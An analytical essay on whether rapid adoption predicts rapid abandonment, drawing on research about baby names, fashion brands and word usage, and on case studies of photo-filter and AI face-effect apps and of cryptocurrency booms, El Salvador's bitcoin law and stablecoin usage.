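Tests of the hype cycle measure whether enthusiasm returns after a fall, which is different from whether the speed of the rise predicts the fall. *How adoption speed affects the abandonment of cultural tastes* (Berger and Le Mens, 2009) provides the best-known evidence on the second question, using more than a century of first names in France and the United States. Berger and Le Mens chose names because companies don't advertise them and new inventions don't make them obsolete, so changes in taste are easier to isolate.

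*Baby names suggest that cultural trends are abandoned more readily…* (Yong, 2009) describes Berger and Le Mens's study of over 2,570 French names and 1,000 American ones. They treated a name as abandoned once it fell below 10% of its past maximum. A name that reached the same popularity 10% faster declined 12.5% faster, and speed of adoption had by far the largest effect of the influences they examined. For example, Charlene and Tricia both peaked at about 0.2% of American baby girls. Charlene took about 40 years to reach that peak and declined slowly, while Tricia rose quickly and soon became less popular than Charlene. Names that rose quickly were also given to fewer babies in total.

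To find out why, Berger and Le Mens asked 661 expectant parents about 30 names. Parents were less keen on names whose popularity had recently jumped, even though the survey gave them no popularity figures. Once the researchers accounted for how much a name seemed like a passing fad, the recent jump no longer affected how much parents liked it. Parents apparently avoided these names because they expected them to go out of fashion, and so helped make them unfashionable.

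Other researchers accept the pattern but not necessarily this explanation. Bentley and Ormerod (2009), in *Traditional models already explain adoption/abandonment pattern*, replied that the pattern doesn't require special assumptions about psychology. Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012), in *You Name It*, reproduced the matching speeds of rise and fall with a model in which names spread like an infection, with delay and memory. The survey is evidence that worry about fads plays some part, but it can't show that such worry accounts for a century of data.

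The study of names also doesn't measure retention, so it is limited as evidence about lasting use. A name "dies" when new parents stop choosing it, but the existing Tricias are still called Tricia. The nearest equivalent for an app is a fall in new sign-ups. The study does rule out a saturated market as the reason for a name's decline, because new parents come along every year.

*The Logic of Fashion Cycles* (Acerbi, Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2012) found the same pattern in American Kennel Club registrations for 154 dog breeds between 1926 and 2005. Breeds that became popular quickly also lost popularity quickly. Registrations again count only newcomers, so a decline doesn't mean that owners gave up their dogs. Acerbi and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a model in which people copy each other's preferences as well as choices.

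Clothing is closer to consumer technology, because companies promote it and customers can stop wearing it. *Why Tastes Lose Popularity and How to Prevent It* (Rackowitz, Veseli and Clement, 2021) tracked German Google searches for 163 brands from January 2004 to February 2020. It started with all 899 brands sold by three leading online retailers in Germany and kept those with enough data and a peak at least a year from either end of that period. For each brand, it fitted one straight line to the rise in searches, over at most two years before the peak, and another to the decline afterwards.

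For each extra point a brand's search index gained per month before its peak, it lost on average another 0.43 points per month afterward. Differences in growth explained about 27% of the variation in decline. The link was stronger for brands with prominent logos and weaker for brands that were more popular overall, while price made no detectable difference. These figures measure searches rather than sales, and a brief burst of news about a brand would make searches rise and fall steeply even if its sales didn't change.

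The choice of cases can badly distort this kind of research. In *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions*, Denrell and Kovács (2015) analyzed 662,868 words that first appeared in the *New York Times* archive between 1990 and 2006, including misspellings and words that never caught on. Their estimates imply that, all else equal, a word whose mentions had just risen would get about 38% fewer mentions the next year than one whose mentions had just fallen. When they repeated the analysis with only the 977 words that had once been popular and later faded, a recent rise instead predicted about 25% more mentions, although this estimate was only weakly significant.

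Someone who studies only famous fads can therefore conclude that popularity leads to more popularity, when the full record suggests the opposite. Attention also often disappears. Of the words in the archive that reached ten or more mentions in a year, 67% later had a year with none. Denrell and Kovács caution that an established practice may drop out of the press and still be in frequent use.

### From names and clothes to tools

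Berger expects the effect to vary by product. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he said that functional products that reveal little about their owners, such as disk drives, run little risk from becoming popular too soon. Yong similarly distinguishes clothes, cars and the gadgets people show off from refrigerators. These are predictions from the theory, which the names study did not test on products.

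Some indirect evidence suggests that people drop things partly because of what others will think. In research described by Stanford GSB (2007), Berger and Chip Heath found that people were more likely to distance themselves from the majority's choices in music and hairstyles than in backpacks and stereos. In the clothing study, the link between rise and fall was also strongest where a logo made the brand easy to recognise. If so, people have less reason to drop a translation app that nobody sees them use.

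But fear of a fad can put people off a tool for purely practical reasons. A 3D television is worth less if studios stop making 3D films, and a smart speaker may stop working if its manufacturer shuts down the servers. Buyers who suspect that a product won't last have good reason to wait, whatever others would think of them for owning it. Berger's distinction is therefore probably too simple for products that depend on continuing support.

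The history of household devices doesn't suggest a simple rule either. Video cassette recorders spread through American homes several times faster than clothes washers, but have since disappeared, while washers remain. This looks like the pattern in the names data, but discs and then streaming replaced the recorder because they did the same job better, and people still watch films at home. Smartphones also spread very fast and have not faded. How long a tool lasts may depend much more on whether something better arrives than on how quickly people first adopted it.

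A proper test would compare tools that do similar jobs but caught on at different speeds, and follow the people who started using each one. If the result for names also applies to tools, users of those that caught on faster should leave sooner, even when the tools work equally well and no better substitute has appeared. The effect should also be larger for something worn on the face, such as camera glasses, than for the same software running unseen on a phone.

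## Camera filters and face effects, and what remained of them

Photo apps come fairly close to that test. Between 2009 and 2022, several apps that altered people's pictures caught on at very different speeds, and there are enough figures to show roughly what happened to each. Most of the figures are downloads, which indicate how many people tried an app, and nobody followed the same users over the years. But the outcomes differed so much that even rough figures show it.

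### Colour filters and the network they helped to start

Lucas Buick and Ryan Dorshorst released Hipstamatic in 2009, an iPhone app that made new photos look as if they came from an old film camera. A colour filter of this kind changes the colour and brightness of every pixel by the same rules, whatever the picture shows, and may add a border, scratches or dark corners. Hipstamatic presented its filters as lenses, films and flashes, and sold extra ones inside the app.

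According to Vice, Hipstamatic won Apple's first App of the Year award in 2010, had 4 million active users, and took in more than $10 million in its second year at $1.99 a copy. Other accounts give 4 million as the number of copies sold, so Vice's figure may be sales, and the app probably had fewer active users.

Instagram launched in October 2010 with similar filters, but it was free and let people follow each other's pictures. It had a million registered users by December. That month, The Marginalian (2010) praised what the filters did to dull iPhone photos, but credited the built-in social network with making the app interesting. In April 2012, The Christian Science Monitor's *Instagram and four other apps that hit it big* reported 30 million downloads on iPhones and iPads, plus 10 million on Android in ten days. Facebook was buying the company for $1 billion. Three months later, Hipstamatic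 laid off all but six of its employees.

People liked the filters in both apps, so enthusiasm for filters can't explain why the two fared so differently. Hipstamatic's founders blame its lack of a social network. The company tried to build one, a feed called Timeline, but staff who saw it pointed out that it was Instagram. Dorshorst told Vice that forcing social features onto a paid creative tool had been a mistake. Users who got bored with the vintage look could drop Hipstamatic and lose very little, but leaving Instagram meant no longer seeing friends' pictures.

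Filter apps that added a social network could also fail. Starmatic, which combined retro filters with photo sharing, launched in September 2012, gained almost 500,000 users and closed in May 2014. By then Instagram had 200 million monthly users, so anyone choosing between the two would find far more of their friends on Instagram. Instagram passed 2 billion monthly users in 2021, after adding video, private messages and many other features, so it's impossible to say how much of that growth was due to filters.

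Hipstamatic never quite disappeared. Appfigures' *Hipstamatic (Re)Launches a Classic to Challenge Instagram Culture* (2023) reports that the app's March 2023 relaunch got little response, though the article's author had hoped it would succeed and had paid for a subscription. The app's 2026 App Store listing describes it as a small independent camera with no algorithm and no promoted posts, and shows about 2,800 ratings.

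### What filters did for a photo

Filters seemed useful to the people who used them. In *Why We Filter Our Photos and How It Impacts Engagement*, Bakhshi, Shamma and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 users of Flickr's mobile photo-sharing app. Six filtered almost every photo, six filtered some, and three knew about filters but didn't use them. Serious hobbyists preferred mild filters that corrected contrast or brightness, because phones then gave them little control over either when taking the picture. Casual photographers wanted their pictures to look fun or unusual before they shared them. They also left some subjects unfiltered, as when one participant photographing a pet wanted to see "that actual frog".

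The researchers then analysed 7.6 million public photos uploaded to Flickr between late 2012 and mid-2013, more than half of them through Instagram. After adjusting for the owner's number of followers, views of the owner's photo page, the account's age and the photo's number of search tags, they found that filtered photos had 21% more views and 45% more comments than unfiltered ones. Filters that added warmth, contrast or exposure did best. Filters that made a photo look old were associated with more views but fewer comments.

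These correlations may not reflect an effect of the filters themselves. In interviews, some participants said that filtering takes effort, so they saved it for photos that deserved it, such as those of special people. Those photos might have drawn more attention even without a filter. Suppose someone has 50 good photos that get 11 views each and 50 ordinary ones that get 8, and that filters make no difference. If this person filters 40 of the good photos and 10 of the ordinary ones, the filtered photos will average 10.4 views and the rest 8.6, the same 21% gap as in the study. Adjusting for followers would not remove the gap, because all the photos belong to the same person.

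*Filtered Food and Nofilter Landscapes in Online Photography* (Bakhshi, Kennedy and colleagues, 2019) examines whether the link between filters and engagement depends on a photo's subject. The study used image recognition to sort 4.9 million photos from Flickr's own app by content. The paper reports that filtering is associated with more engagement for photos of food and people, but less for nature, outdoor scenes, low light and text. Filtered nature photos had 18% fewer views.

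The last claim looks too strong. In the paper's model, a filter has a general coefficient of +0.19 for views, and nature photos have an additional −0.17. Read in the usual way, the second number is the difference between nature photos and the baseline, so the total for nature photos is +0.02, or about 2% more views, which is practically no effect. For photos of people, the total is +0.43, or about 54% more views. The effect of filters does seem to depend on the subject, but these numbers don't show that a filter makes people avoid a landscape. The exact sizes are also doubtful, because the paper's discussion gives overall differences of 62% and 141% where its results give 21% and 45%. The researchers say that they "cannot make any causal claims". Supporting one would require showing the same photo to randomly chosen viewers with and without the filter.

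### Snapchat's face lenses

Developers were already selling apps that made faces look silly before Snapchat offered the effect. FatBooth, which made people look overweight, cost $0.99 in 2010 and became one of the most downloaded paid apps in Apple's App Store. Snapchat, a messaging app known for photos that disappear, introduced its Lenses in 2015. A Lens finds the eyes, nose and mouth in each frame of video, fits a flexible mesh to them, and draws on the mesh, so dog ears, for example, move with the head. The Lenses were free and built into an app people already used to talk to their friends.

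Snapchat's Lenses are the best-documented case of lasting use among these effects. In October 2019, Snapchat had 210 million daily users, and chief executive Evan Spiegel said that each used its augmented reality features (graphics added to the camera's view) nearly 30 times a day on average (The Verge, 2019). For the third quarter of 2025, Snap reported 8 billion Lens uses a day and more than 350 million people using augmented reality on an average day (*Third quarter revenue increased 10% year-over-year to $1,507 million*). These are the company's own counts, and it may have changed what it counts as a use between the two dates. But even allowing generously for that, hundreds of millions of people were still using Lenses daily ten years after launch.

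Snapchat as a whole has nearly stopped growing, so a popular function evidently doesn't guarantee a company's growth. Hutchinson (2026), in *Snapchat posts modest user increase in Q3*, reports 495 million daily users, only 2 million more than in the previous quarter, with no growth in North America or Europe.

The newer Lenses that use generative AI have a weaker record so far. By late 2025, more than 500 million people had used them a little over 6 billion times in total. That is about 12 uses each, and the total is less than a single day's use of all Lenses. Some people value AI effects more than this average suggests. *Snap has more than 30 million paid subscribers* (Bell, 2026) reports that Snapchat's heaviest users seem quite willing to pay for them. However, the 30 million figure covers all of Snap's paid plans, including storage, so not all of those subscribers are paying for effects.

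### Prisma and FaceApp

Prisma, released in June 2016, turned photos into imitations of famous paintings. It used a neural network, software that learns patterns from examples, to redraw the objects in a photo with the colours and brushwork of the chosen artwork. People downloaded it more than 7.5 million times in a week. By the end of July it had 12.5 million installations but only about 1.5 million active users, which suggests that many people had already stopped using it.

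Even so, Facebook, Google, Apple, Tencent and ByteDance all held talks with Prisma's founders, according to NPR, but none of them bought the company. The Verge's *AI-powered filter app Prisma wants to sell its tech to other companies* reported that in August 2017 the company planned to keep the app going but concentrate on selling image-analysis tools to businesses. That plan did not succeed either.

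Almost a decade later, AppGoblin's *Prisma Art Effect Photo Editor* lists 63 million Android installs and an estimated 51,000 monthly users, or about one user for every 1,200 installs. This ratio is low for any old app, because people replace their phones and the install count never goes down. Still, 51,000 monthly users is very few for an app that once gained millions in a week.

FaceApp went viral in 2017, faded, and went viral again in 2019. Founder Yaroslav Goncharov explained in a 2017 note, reprinted in Product Hunt's *About last week's viral app…*, that the app used neural networks to change a face while keeping the photo realistic. With one tap, users could add a smile or change the person's age or gender. In June 2019 it was getting about 65,000 new users a day, according to Sensor Tower figures in Business Insider. In July, celebrities started posting pictures of themselves as old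 people, and the app gained 12.7 million new users within days.

*Top Apps Worldwide for July 2019 by Downloads* (Chan, 2019), also using Sensor Tower data, puts the month's total at more than 63 million installs, 64 times as many as in July 2018. Statista, using figures from the data firm Priori Data, reports nearly 30 million for July and describes the 2017 craze as much smaller. The Statista article appeared during the craze, so its figure probably leaves out part of the month.

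In July 2018, FaceApp was getting about a million installs a month and its popularity seemed to have passed. A year later it was the most downloaded app in the world outside games. FaceApp could already change a person's age in 2017, though the ageing effect may have become more convincing in the meantime. The second craze seems to owe more to who was posting than to a new function, much as in the models where enthusiasm changes on its own.

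### Lensa's "Magic Avatars"

Prisma Labs, the company behind Prisma, also had a second craze, with Lensa, a photo editor it had offered since 2018. In late November 2022, within days of ChatGPT's launch, it added a feature called Magic Avatars to the app. PetaPixel's *Photo Editing App Soars to Top of Apple Charts* explains that users uploaded 10 to 20 selfies, which the company used to train a model based on Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator. The model then produced entirely new portraits of the user in styles such as pop art or anime.

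Sensor Tower, cited by PetaPixel, counted 219,000 downloads of Lensa in October 2022 and 1.6 million in November. Statista's *Number of Lensa AI app downloads worldwide* (2023), which uses estimates from AppMagic, gives almost 2 million for November, 19.3 million for December and 1.4 million for January 2023, a 93% fall from December to January. After the craze, monthly downloads were roughly back to their level of two years earlier, about 1.6 million in January 2021, well before Magic Avatars.

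A fall in downloads doesn't show that users left, since those who wanted the app already had it. But an avatar is close to a one-off purchase, because somebody with 50 flattering portraits has little reason to order 50 more soon. One of the company's investors told NPR that if the craze followed the same course as Prisma's in 2016, everyone would have forgotten about the avatars within four months.

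Estimates of how much money Lensa made conflict badly. Two of them exclude the fees that Apple and Google keep. Both come from the analytics firm Appfigures, in *Lensa AI's Success Leads to AI Art Having a Big Moment* (2022) and *Is the Ride Over for Lensa AI (and AI-Generated Art)?*.

| Source | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor Tower, in PetaPixel | 2018 to about the start of December 2022 | almost $29 million spent by customers |
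| Appfigures | running total in mid-December 2022 | $25 million after fees |
| Appfigures | 60 days to January 2023 | $37.5 million after fees |
| Company official, in NPR | November 2022 alone | more than $70 million |

The official's figure is hard to believe for November. It would mean at least $35 for every new download, when a pack of avatars started at $3.99 and the feature only arrived near the end of the month. Existing users bought avatars too, but surely not enough to explain the difference. Perhaps the official meant the whole craze. Store fees are usually 15 to 30%, so Appfigures' last estimate implies that customers spent between $44 million and $54 million, which is at least roughly comparable to the official's figure.

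The daily figures don't agree either. Appfigures estimates that Lensa alone earned over $2 million on its best day, after fees. 9to5Mac's *AI chat may be the current big thing* reports an estimate from another firm, Apptopia, that Lensa and more than a dozen similar apps together took in only about $1.8 million a day at their peak. At least one of these estimates must be wrong. They are more useful for tracing the craze, which rose steeply in late November and fell steeply after mid-December, than for measuring how much the apps earned.

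Daily downloads for the group as a whole fell from a peak of 4.3 million to about 952,000, and spending fell to about $507,000 a day. Apptopia's analyst called the episode another passing fad, but both figures were still above those for the apps' worst days in November, before the peak, when they had 840,000 downloads and took in $370,000. Many people evidently wanted to alter photos of faces with AI both before and after the surge of attention.

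### Where the functions went

Much of what people once did with filters now happens elsewhere, often without their noticing.

The hobbyists in the Flickr interviews used filters to fix dull skies and poor exposure. Phone cameras now make many of these corrections automatically. A modern phone typically takes several frames in quick succession, merges them, brightens the dark areas and reduces the grain before its owner sees the picture. This use of filters has lasted in the sense that the corrections are still made, but that is weaker evidence of demand, because phones make them whether or not anyone asks. Instagram did not necessarily lead to this processing, as phone makers had their own reason to improve pictures from tiny lenses and sensors.

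The playful uses moved into messaging and video apps, where effects are one feature among many. Video-call programs blur the user's background or smooth their skin, and Snapchat offers effects on a larger scale with its Lenses. Separate apps can also last if they do something people need repeatedly. Facetune, a selfie-retouching app released in 2013, still had 4.6 million downloads in the third quarter of 2022, down from almost 15 million in the second quarter of 2020, according to Statista's *Number of Facetune downloads*.

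People may keep using a product that isn't good for them, and the obvious worry with face effects is body image. Someone who sees a smoothed and slimmed version of their face every day may become less happy with their real one. Lensa drew complaints about how it portrayed women's bodies and dark skin, according to NPR, though its avatars usually flattered the person who ordered them. Hutchinson cites a Pew survey in which around 55% of American teenagers used Snapchat, so any harm from face effects could reach many young people. Usage figures don't show whether it does. Neither Flickr study measured how people felt about their own appearance, and a filter could bring someone more comments while making them feel worse. The TikTok experiment found a similar gap between how much people used a product and whether they were glad it existed.

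### Forecasting the product, the function or the company

At the height of any of these crazes, a forecaster could have asked whether people would keep using the app, whether they would keep doing what it let them do, or whether its maker would prosper, and these questions often had different answers.

Early growth was a bad guide to which apps would last. Prisma had more than seven times as many downloads after a week as Instagram had registered users after two months. Many more people owned smartphones in 2016 than in 2010, so the comparison overstates Prisma's lead, but only a very large correction would make Instagram the faster starter. How much users stood to lose by leaving seems a better guide, and a forecaster could have asked about that in the first month.

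Anyone forecasting a company's future had to account for events that had little to do with photos. Prisma Labs spent $600,000 defending a trademark lawsuit. Its talks with Snap broke down over visas, and people close to the company told NPR that buyers and investors were wary of its Russian connections. In March 2022 it laid off 30% of its staff, eight months before it released the most lucrative product it had made. Prisma Labs has outlived the crazes for its products but hasn't become another Instagram. It still offers Prisma and Lensa and advertises more than 200 million downloads.

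A forecast of whether a technology will be useful should be about its function. "People will go on altering their pictures" would have been correct at every point from 2009 onwards, but portrait painters flattered their sitters centuries ago, and a forecast that broad could hardly fail. A useful forecast specifies a function and a number in advance. A prediction in 2015 that at least 100 million people a day would be using moving face effects ten years later would have been bold and, going by Snap's figures, right. The same prediction for photos redrawn as paintings would probably have been wrong. Five well-known crazes are too few to show how often such forecasts succeed.

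A correct forecast about a function doesn't settle which company will provide it. In August 2016, Instagram copied Snapchat's Stories, the photo and video posts that vanish after a day, and Instagram's chief executive admitted the copying. By January 2019, Instagram's version had 500 million daily users, more than twice as many as all of Snapchat had in October 2019.

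## Cryptocurrencies and the uses that outlasted the booms

Cryptocurrencies are digital tokens that people can own and transfer without a bank keeping the accounts. The promised function is on record from the start, so one can compare it with what people ended up doing. Nakamoto (2008), in *Bitcoin*, proposed electronic cash that people could send each other directly online, without going through a financial institution. (Nakamoto is a pseudonym, and nobody has shown convincingly who was behind it.)

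Digital cash is easy to copy, so a dishonest person could spend the same coin twice. Banks prevent this by keeping a record of who has what. Bitcoin replaces the bank with a public record of all transactions, the blockchain, which thousands of computers store and check. In a process called mining, computers compete to add each batch of transactions by solving a puzzle through a huge amount of trial and error. The owner of the first computer to solve it earns newly created bitcoins. To change an old payment, someone would have to redo the puzzles for that batch and every later one faster than the rest of the network, which would cost far too much to be worthwhile.

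Nakamoto's *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper* (2008), the email announcing the design, lists its main properties. The list includes having no mint and letting people stay anonymous, but not making money from a rising price.

### Coins, tokens and digital collectibles

The Bitcoin network started in January 2009, and a bitcoin cost about $1 in February 2011. Since then the price has soared and crashed several times.

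| Boom | Price at the peak | Low point afterwards | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | about $1,100 (late 2013) | about $200 (January 2015) | about 80% |
| 2017 | almost $20,000 (December 2017) | about $3,200 (December 2018) | about 84% |
| 2021 | $69,000 (November 2021) | about $15,500 (November 2022) | about 78% |

The price then passed $120,000 in October 2025 and was down to about $80,000 by September 2026, according to *Bitcoin in El Salvador after 5 years* (Muth, 2026). A price recovery doesn't mean that more people pay for things with bitcoin, though promoters treat these recoveries as proof that every technology climbs out of its trough.

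The 2017 boom spread to initial coin offerings, in which a start-up sold a new token to the public to fund a project. Buyers often hoped to use the token in a future service or sell it to someone who wanted to. The largest sale, for a blockchain called EOS, raised about $4 billion by June 2018. The EOS token reached about $22 that April but had fallen below $2 by December. Benedetti and Kostovetsky, two finance researchers, used Twitter activity to judge whether start-ups were still active, and found that fewer than half were four months after their sale ended.

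In 2021 the excitement moved to non-fungible tokens, or NFTs. An NFT is a blockchain entry that records who owns an item, usually a digital picture. It doesn't stop others from copying the picture, and it doesn't normally transfer the copyright. Monthly trading fell 97%, from about $17 billion in January 2022 to $466 million that September, according to Dune Analytics. The January figure greatly overstates interest, because many traders were selling NFTs to themselves to earn rewards from new marketplaces. Prices did fall, though. An NFT of the first tweet sold for $2.9 million in March 2021, and when its owner tried to auction it a year later, the best offer was about $280.

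### When joining raises the price

People buy cryptocurrencies in the hope of selling them at a profit, which makes adoption figures much harder to interpret than those for Prisma, an app nobody downloaded to resell. A rising price attracts buyers, and their purchases push the price up further, so the number of users can grow for months without anyone finding the technology useful for payments. Some buyers may also take the price as evidence that others know something they don't, as in an information cascade.

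Bitcoin differs from the fax machine, which became more useful for sending documents as more people bought one. When somebody buys bitcoin, existing holders get richer, but it becomes no easier for them to buy groceries with it unless the new buyer runs a shop.

*Crypto trading and Bitcoin prices* (Auer, Cornelli and colleagues, 2022) compares the bitcoin price with the use of cryptocurrency trading apps. The working paper, from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, uses Sensor Tower's estimates of downloads and usage for more than 200 apps in 95 countries between August 2015 and June 2022. Over that period, daily users rose from around 119,000 to a peak of more than 32.5 million. Their number closely followed the bitcoin price, with a correlation above 0.9 and an average lag of about two months.

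A 1% higher price went with about 1.1% more daily users, or 0.9% after adjusting for stock markets, gold, inflation and several other influences. Auer and colleagues describe this as new users entering the market. But their main measure, daily active users, would also rise if existing users opened the app more often to check what their coins were worth. The effect on first-time buyers could therefore be smaller.

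To test whether the price was driving the inflow of users, the researchers looked at two occasions when it fell for reasons unconnected with users in most countries. In May 2021 China announced a crackdown on mining. The price dropped by 39% in about three weeks, and the inflow of users outside China slowed by 30%. In January 2022 unrest in Kazakhstan, where many miners had moved, disrupted mining again. The price fell by 19%, and the inflow elsewhere slowed by 15%. This is better evidence than the correlation, but it isn't conclusive, because news of a government crackdown could have put people off directly.

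A statistical model of monthly changes also found an effect in the other direction. An unexpected rise of 12 percentage points in users immediately raised the price by 6 points, while a 15-point rise in the price raised user numbers by 3 points. At those rates, an extra 10% on the price would bring in roughly 2% more users, who would add about another 1% to the price. Each round would be a tenth the size of the last, so the loop would amplify a boom but not sustain it alone. These immediate effects somewhat understate the loop, because a price shock kept attracting users for seven months.

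The app data give limited support to the claim, made by many supporters, that people turn to bitcoin because they distrust banks or lack access to them. The price had a stronger effect on use in countries with more bank branches and more users of ordinary payment apps, which would be surprising if people wanted to replace either. But the effect was also stronger where regulation was poor and corruption was less well controlled. Nearly 40% of users were men under 35, who tend to be more willing to take financial risks.

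The number of users is uncertain. By mid-2022 the apps had a combined total of about 700 million monthly users, more than three times the 220 million people estimated to own cryptocurrency worldwide a year earlier. Most of the gap probably comes from counting people with several apps more than once.

### How many users lost money

About 73% of users downloaded their app when bitcoin cost more than $20,000, above its October 2022 price. Any of them who bought bitcoin that day and held it had lost money by that October. Auer and colleagues also simulated users buying $100 of bitcoin in the month they joined and each month after. In this simulation, 81% had lost money, and the median investor had lost $431 of the $900 invested.

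Both figures depend heavily on the end date chosen. At the September 2026 price of about $80,000, everyone who bought bitcoin during the study period and kept it would be ahead, before inflation and fees, since it never cost more than $69,000 in those years. But it's hard to know how many kept it. People who buy because the price is rising may well sell once it falls, and many bought other coins that never recovered. The study also found that as the price rose, the largest holders tended to sell while small holders bought, so some of the money that small buyers lost went to people who had owned bitcoin for much longer.

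The losses and later gains are weak evidence of whether cryptocurrencies are useful, because people can value something that leaves them with less money, such as a holiday, and can profit from a coin that has no use except resale.

### El Salvador's attempt to make bitcoin everyday money

Bitcoin might fail as cash even if it were a good technology, because shops and customers may each wait for the other to start using it, as early fax buyers did. If that is the only obstacle, a large enough push for adoption should overcome it.

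On 7 September 2021, El Salvador became the first country to make bitcoin legal tender, alongside the US dollar, which it had used since 2001. The law required businesses to accept bitcoin. According to *Bitcóin en El Salvador* (Ayala, 2026), the government promised wider access to finance, easier payments, cheaper remittances (money that migrants send home) and new investment. Only about 30% of adults had a bank account. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) calculated that moving some remittances to the new system could save migrants in the United States up to about $54 million a year. That is at most about $18 a year for each of the roughly three million migrants, so even success would have saved most families a fairly modest amount.

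The government also launched Chivo Wallet, an app for holding and sending both bitcoin and dollars, and gave every citizen who signed up $30 in bitcoin, almost four days' pay at the minimum wage for farm workers. Drivers who paid with Chivo got cheaper petrol. Transfers, conversions and cash withdrawals were free, whereas an ordinary bitcoin transaction had cost more than $60 in April 2021, when enthusiasm was intense. Bitcoin's network can process only a handful of transactions a second, so users bid up fees when it is busy, which makes bitcoin less useful as cash during a boom.

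Alvarez, Argente and Van Patten (2023), in *Are cryptocurrencies currencies?*, published in *Science*, examined what came of this push. The government released little data, so they commissioned interviews with 1,800 households across the country in February 2022. Interviewers went in person because a phone or internet survey would have missed people without a phone or a connection, who were among those the policy was supposed to help. The researchers also traced Chivo's transactions on the blockchain. Their working paper, *Are Cryptocurrencies Currencies?* (2022), gives these results:

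| What people had done by February 2022 | Share of adults surveyed |
|---|---|
| Heard of Chivo | 68% |
| Downloaded it | 53.5% |
| Kept using it after spending the bonus | 20.6% |
| Kept using it for bitcoin | under 10% |
| Paid taxes with it | 5% |
| Received remittances in bitcoin through it | 3% |

The bonus was the main reason for downloading the app. About 40% of downloads took place in the first month, when Google searches for "bitcoin" and "chivo" also peaked, and almost nobody downloaded it in 2022. The median person said the smallest bonus that would still have persuaded them was $20.

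About 39% of the people who downloaded Chivo carried on using it (20.6 divided by 53.5). That is far more than the few percent of users an ordinary app keeps for 30 days, but one transaction after spending the bonus was enough to count as carrying on. In a typical month, the median person in this group made one payment in dollars and none in bitcoin. The average was 9.2 payments in dollars and 2.3 in bitcoin, but a small number of very active users accounted for much of both. People who carried on using Chivo were more likely than other downloaders to be young, male and educated, and to have a bank account.

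Businesses also showed little interest. Although the law required them to accept bitcoin, only about 20% did, and 11.4% had made sales in it. Of the firms with bitcoin sales, 88% converted the money into dollars.

The app's faults are the best argument against reading too much into these results. Kapsoli and Ponce (2025), in *Bitcoin and Financial Inclusion*, an IMF staff paper completed in 2023, mention frequent complaints about technical problems and identity fraud. Many people also distrusted the system. But the same app offered both bitcoin and dollars without fees, and people mostly chose dollars, which largely rules out Chivo's defects as an explanation. Salvadorans already had a stable currency, however, so the results may not apply to a country with 50% inflation, where a volatile coin has weaker competition.

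Crypto use did not increase later. Kapsoli and Ponce report that 1.75% of remittances arrived through crypto wallets over the first year or so. In the first seven months of 2026, according to Muth, $41 million of the $5.9 billion in remittances arrived that way, or 0.7%. Muth also cites a software developer who tried to pay with bitcoin at a restaurant in El Zonte, the surfing village that promoters called Bitcoin Beach. It was the restaurant's first bitcoin payment that month.

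El Salvador had more success with a conventional payment system than with Bitcoin. In June 2021, its central bank launched Transfer365, a free system for near-instant transfers between banks. By late 2022, it was handling more transactions than the comparable private network. It had an advantage because every bank was required to join, but it did little for people without accounts. Bitcoin, on which the government had spent about 0.7% of GDP, was supposed to help them, but Kapsoli and Ponce found no evidence that it had.

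On 29 January 2025, El Salvador's legislature voted 55 to 2 to make accepting bitcoin voluntary, according to Digital Watch's *El Salvador removes Bitcoin mandate*. The change was a condition of a $1.4 billion IMF loan. People could also no longer pay taxes in bitcoin. Sources disagree about whether bitcoin is still legal tender. Muth writes that it is not, while Global Finance's *El Salvador Alters Bitcoin Policy* says that the law dropped the word "currency" but kept the "legal tender" label.

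By September 2026, a private company had taken over most of Chivo, El Salvador's state bitcoin wallet, but the government still held about $620 million in bitcoin. El Salvador had tried harder than any other country to make bitcoin everyday money, yet the use that lasted there was holding it as an investment.

### How Americans use cryptocurrency

The same is true in the United States, where nobody had to accept cryptocurrency. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, asks about it in a yearly survey of household finances. Digital Watch's *US crypto usage rises to 10% in 2025, Fed reports* gives the share of adults who used it for any purpose as 12% in 2021, 7% in 2023, 8% in 2024 and 10% in 2025. The survey is conducted online, and the Federal Reserve warns that respondents may be more comfortable with technology than the population as a whole.

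About 9% of adults held cryptocurrency as an investment in 2025, 2% bought something or made a payment with it, and 1% used it to send money to family or friends, according to RWA Times (2026). Some people did more than one of these, so the share who used it as money in some way was between 2%, if everyone who sent money also made payments, and 3%, if nobody did both. Roughly 7 to 8% of adults only held it, though rounding could shift these figures by a point.

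Cryptocurrency is still used less for payments than for investment. Blockworks' *Income Impacts How Consumers Use Crypto, Fed Report Says* reported that 3% of adults used it for purchases or transfers in 2021. Four years later, the share had not noticeably increased, despite a new record price. Since January 2024, American investors have been able to use an ordinary brokerage account to buy shares in funds that own bitcoin, even though bitcoin was intended to work without financial institutions.

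Some of the few people who pay with crypto may need it. Ding (2026), in *10% of Americans Used Crypto in 2025, Fed Report Says*, reports that 6% of adults without a bank account use crypto for transactions, compared with 2% of those with one. But only about 6% of American adults lack an account, so at these rates about five in six of the people who use crypto for transactions already have one.

### Stablecoins and the problem of counting payments

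Stablecoins avoid the volatility that makes bitcoin awkward as money. A stablecoin is a token tied to an ordinary currency, almost always the dollar. Usually a company issues it, keeps dollars or short-term government debt in reserve, and promises to redeem each token for $1. But TerraUSD, which relied on trading with a sister token instead of a proper reserve, collapsed in May 2022. Together the two tokens lost roughly $40 billion in value.

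Traders were the first large group of stablecoin users. They wanted somewhere to keep their money between bets without sending it back to a bank. Trading remains a major use, but others have grown alongside it, and the total value of stablecoins passed $300 billion in October 2025. Somebody in Nigeria or Turkey can hold dollars on a phone while the local currency loses value, or receive dollars from abroad on a Sunday. In a 2024 survey sponsored by Visa, covering about 2,500 cryptocurrency users in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Turkey, 47% named saving in dollars as a reason for using stablecoins, just behind trading at 50%. Because the survey covered only people who already used cryptocurrency, it doesn't measure how common either reason is among the general public.

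Stablecoins are also a better test of whether people find cryptocurrencies useful. They are designed to hold a steady price, so people don't buy them hoping the price will rise. Speculation still inflates the usage figures, because traders use stablecoins to buy and sell other coins.

Promoters like to quote the total value of transfers, which was about $33 trillion in 2025 according to the data firm Artemis. Most of that is not payment in the normal sense, because the total includes automated trading, exchanges moving money between their own accounts, and several steps of the same transaction. For example, when a worker in Dubai sends $100 to a sister in Manila, a transfer company might move the tokens from an exchange to its own wallet, then to a partner and finally to the sister. The blockchain would then show $300 of transfers for one $100 payment.

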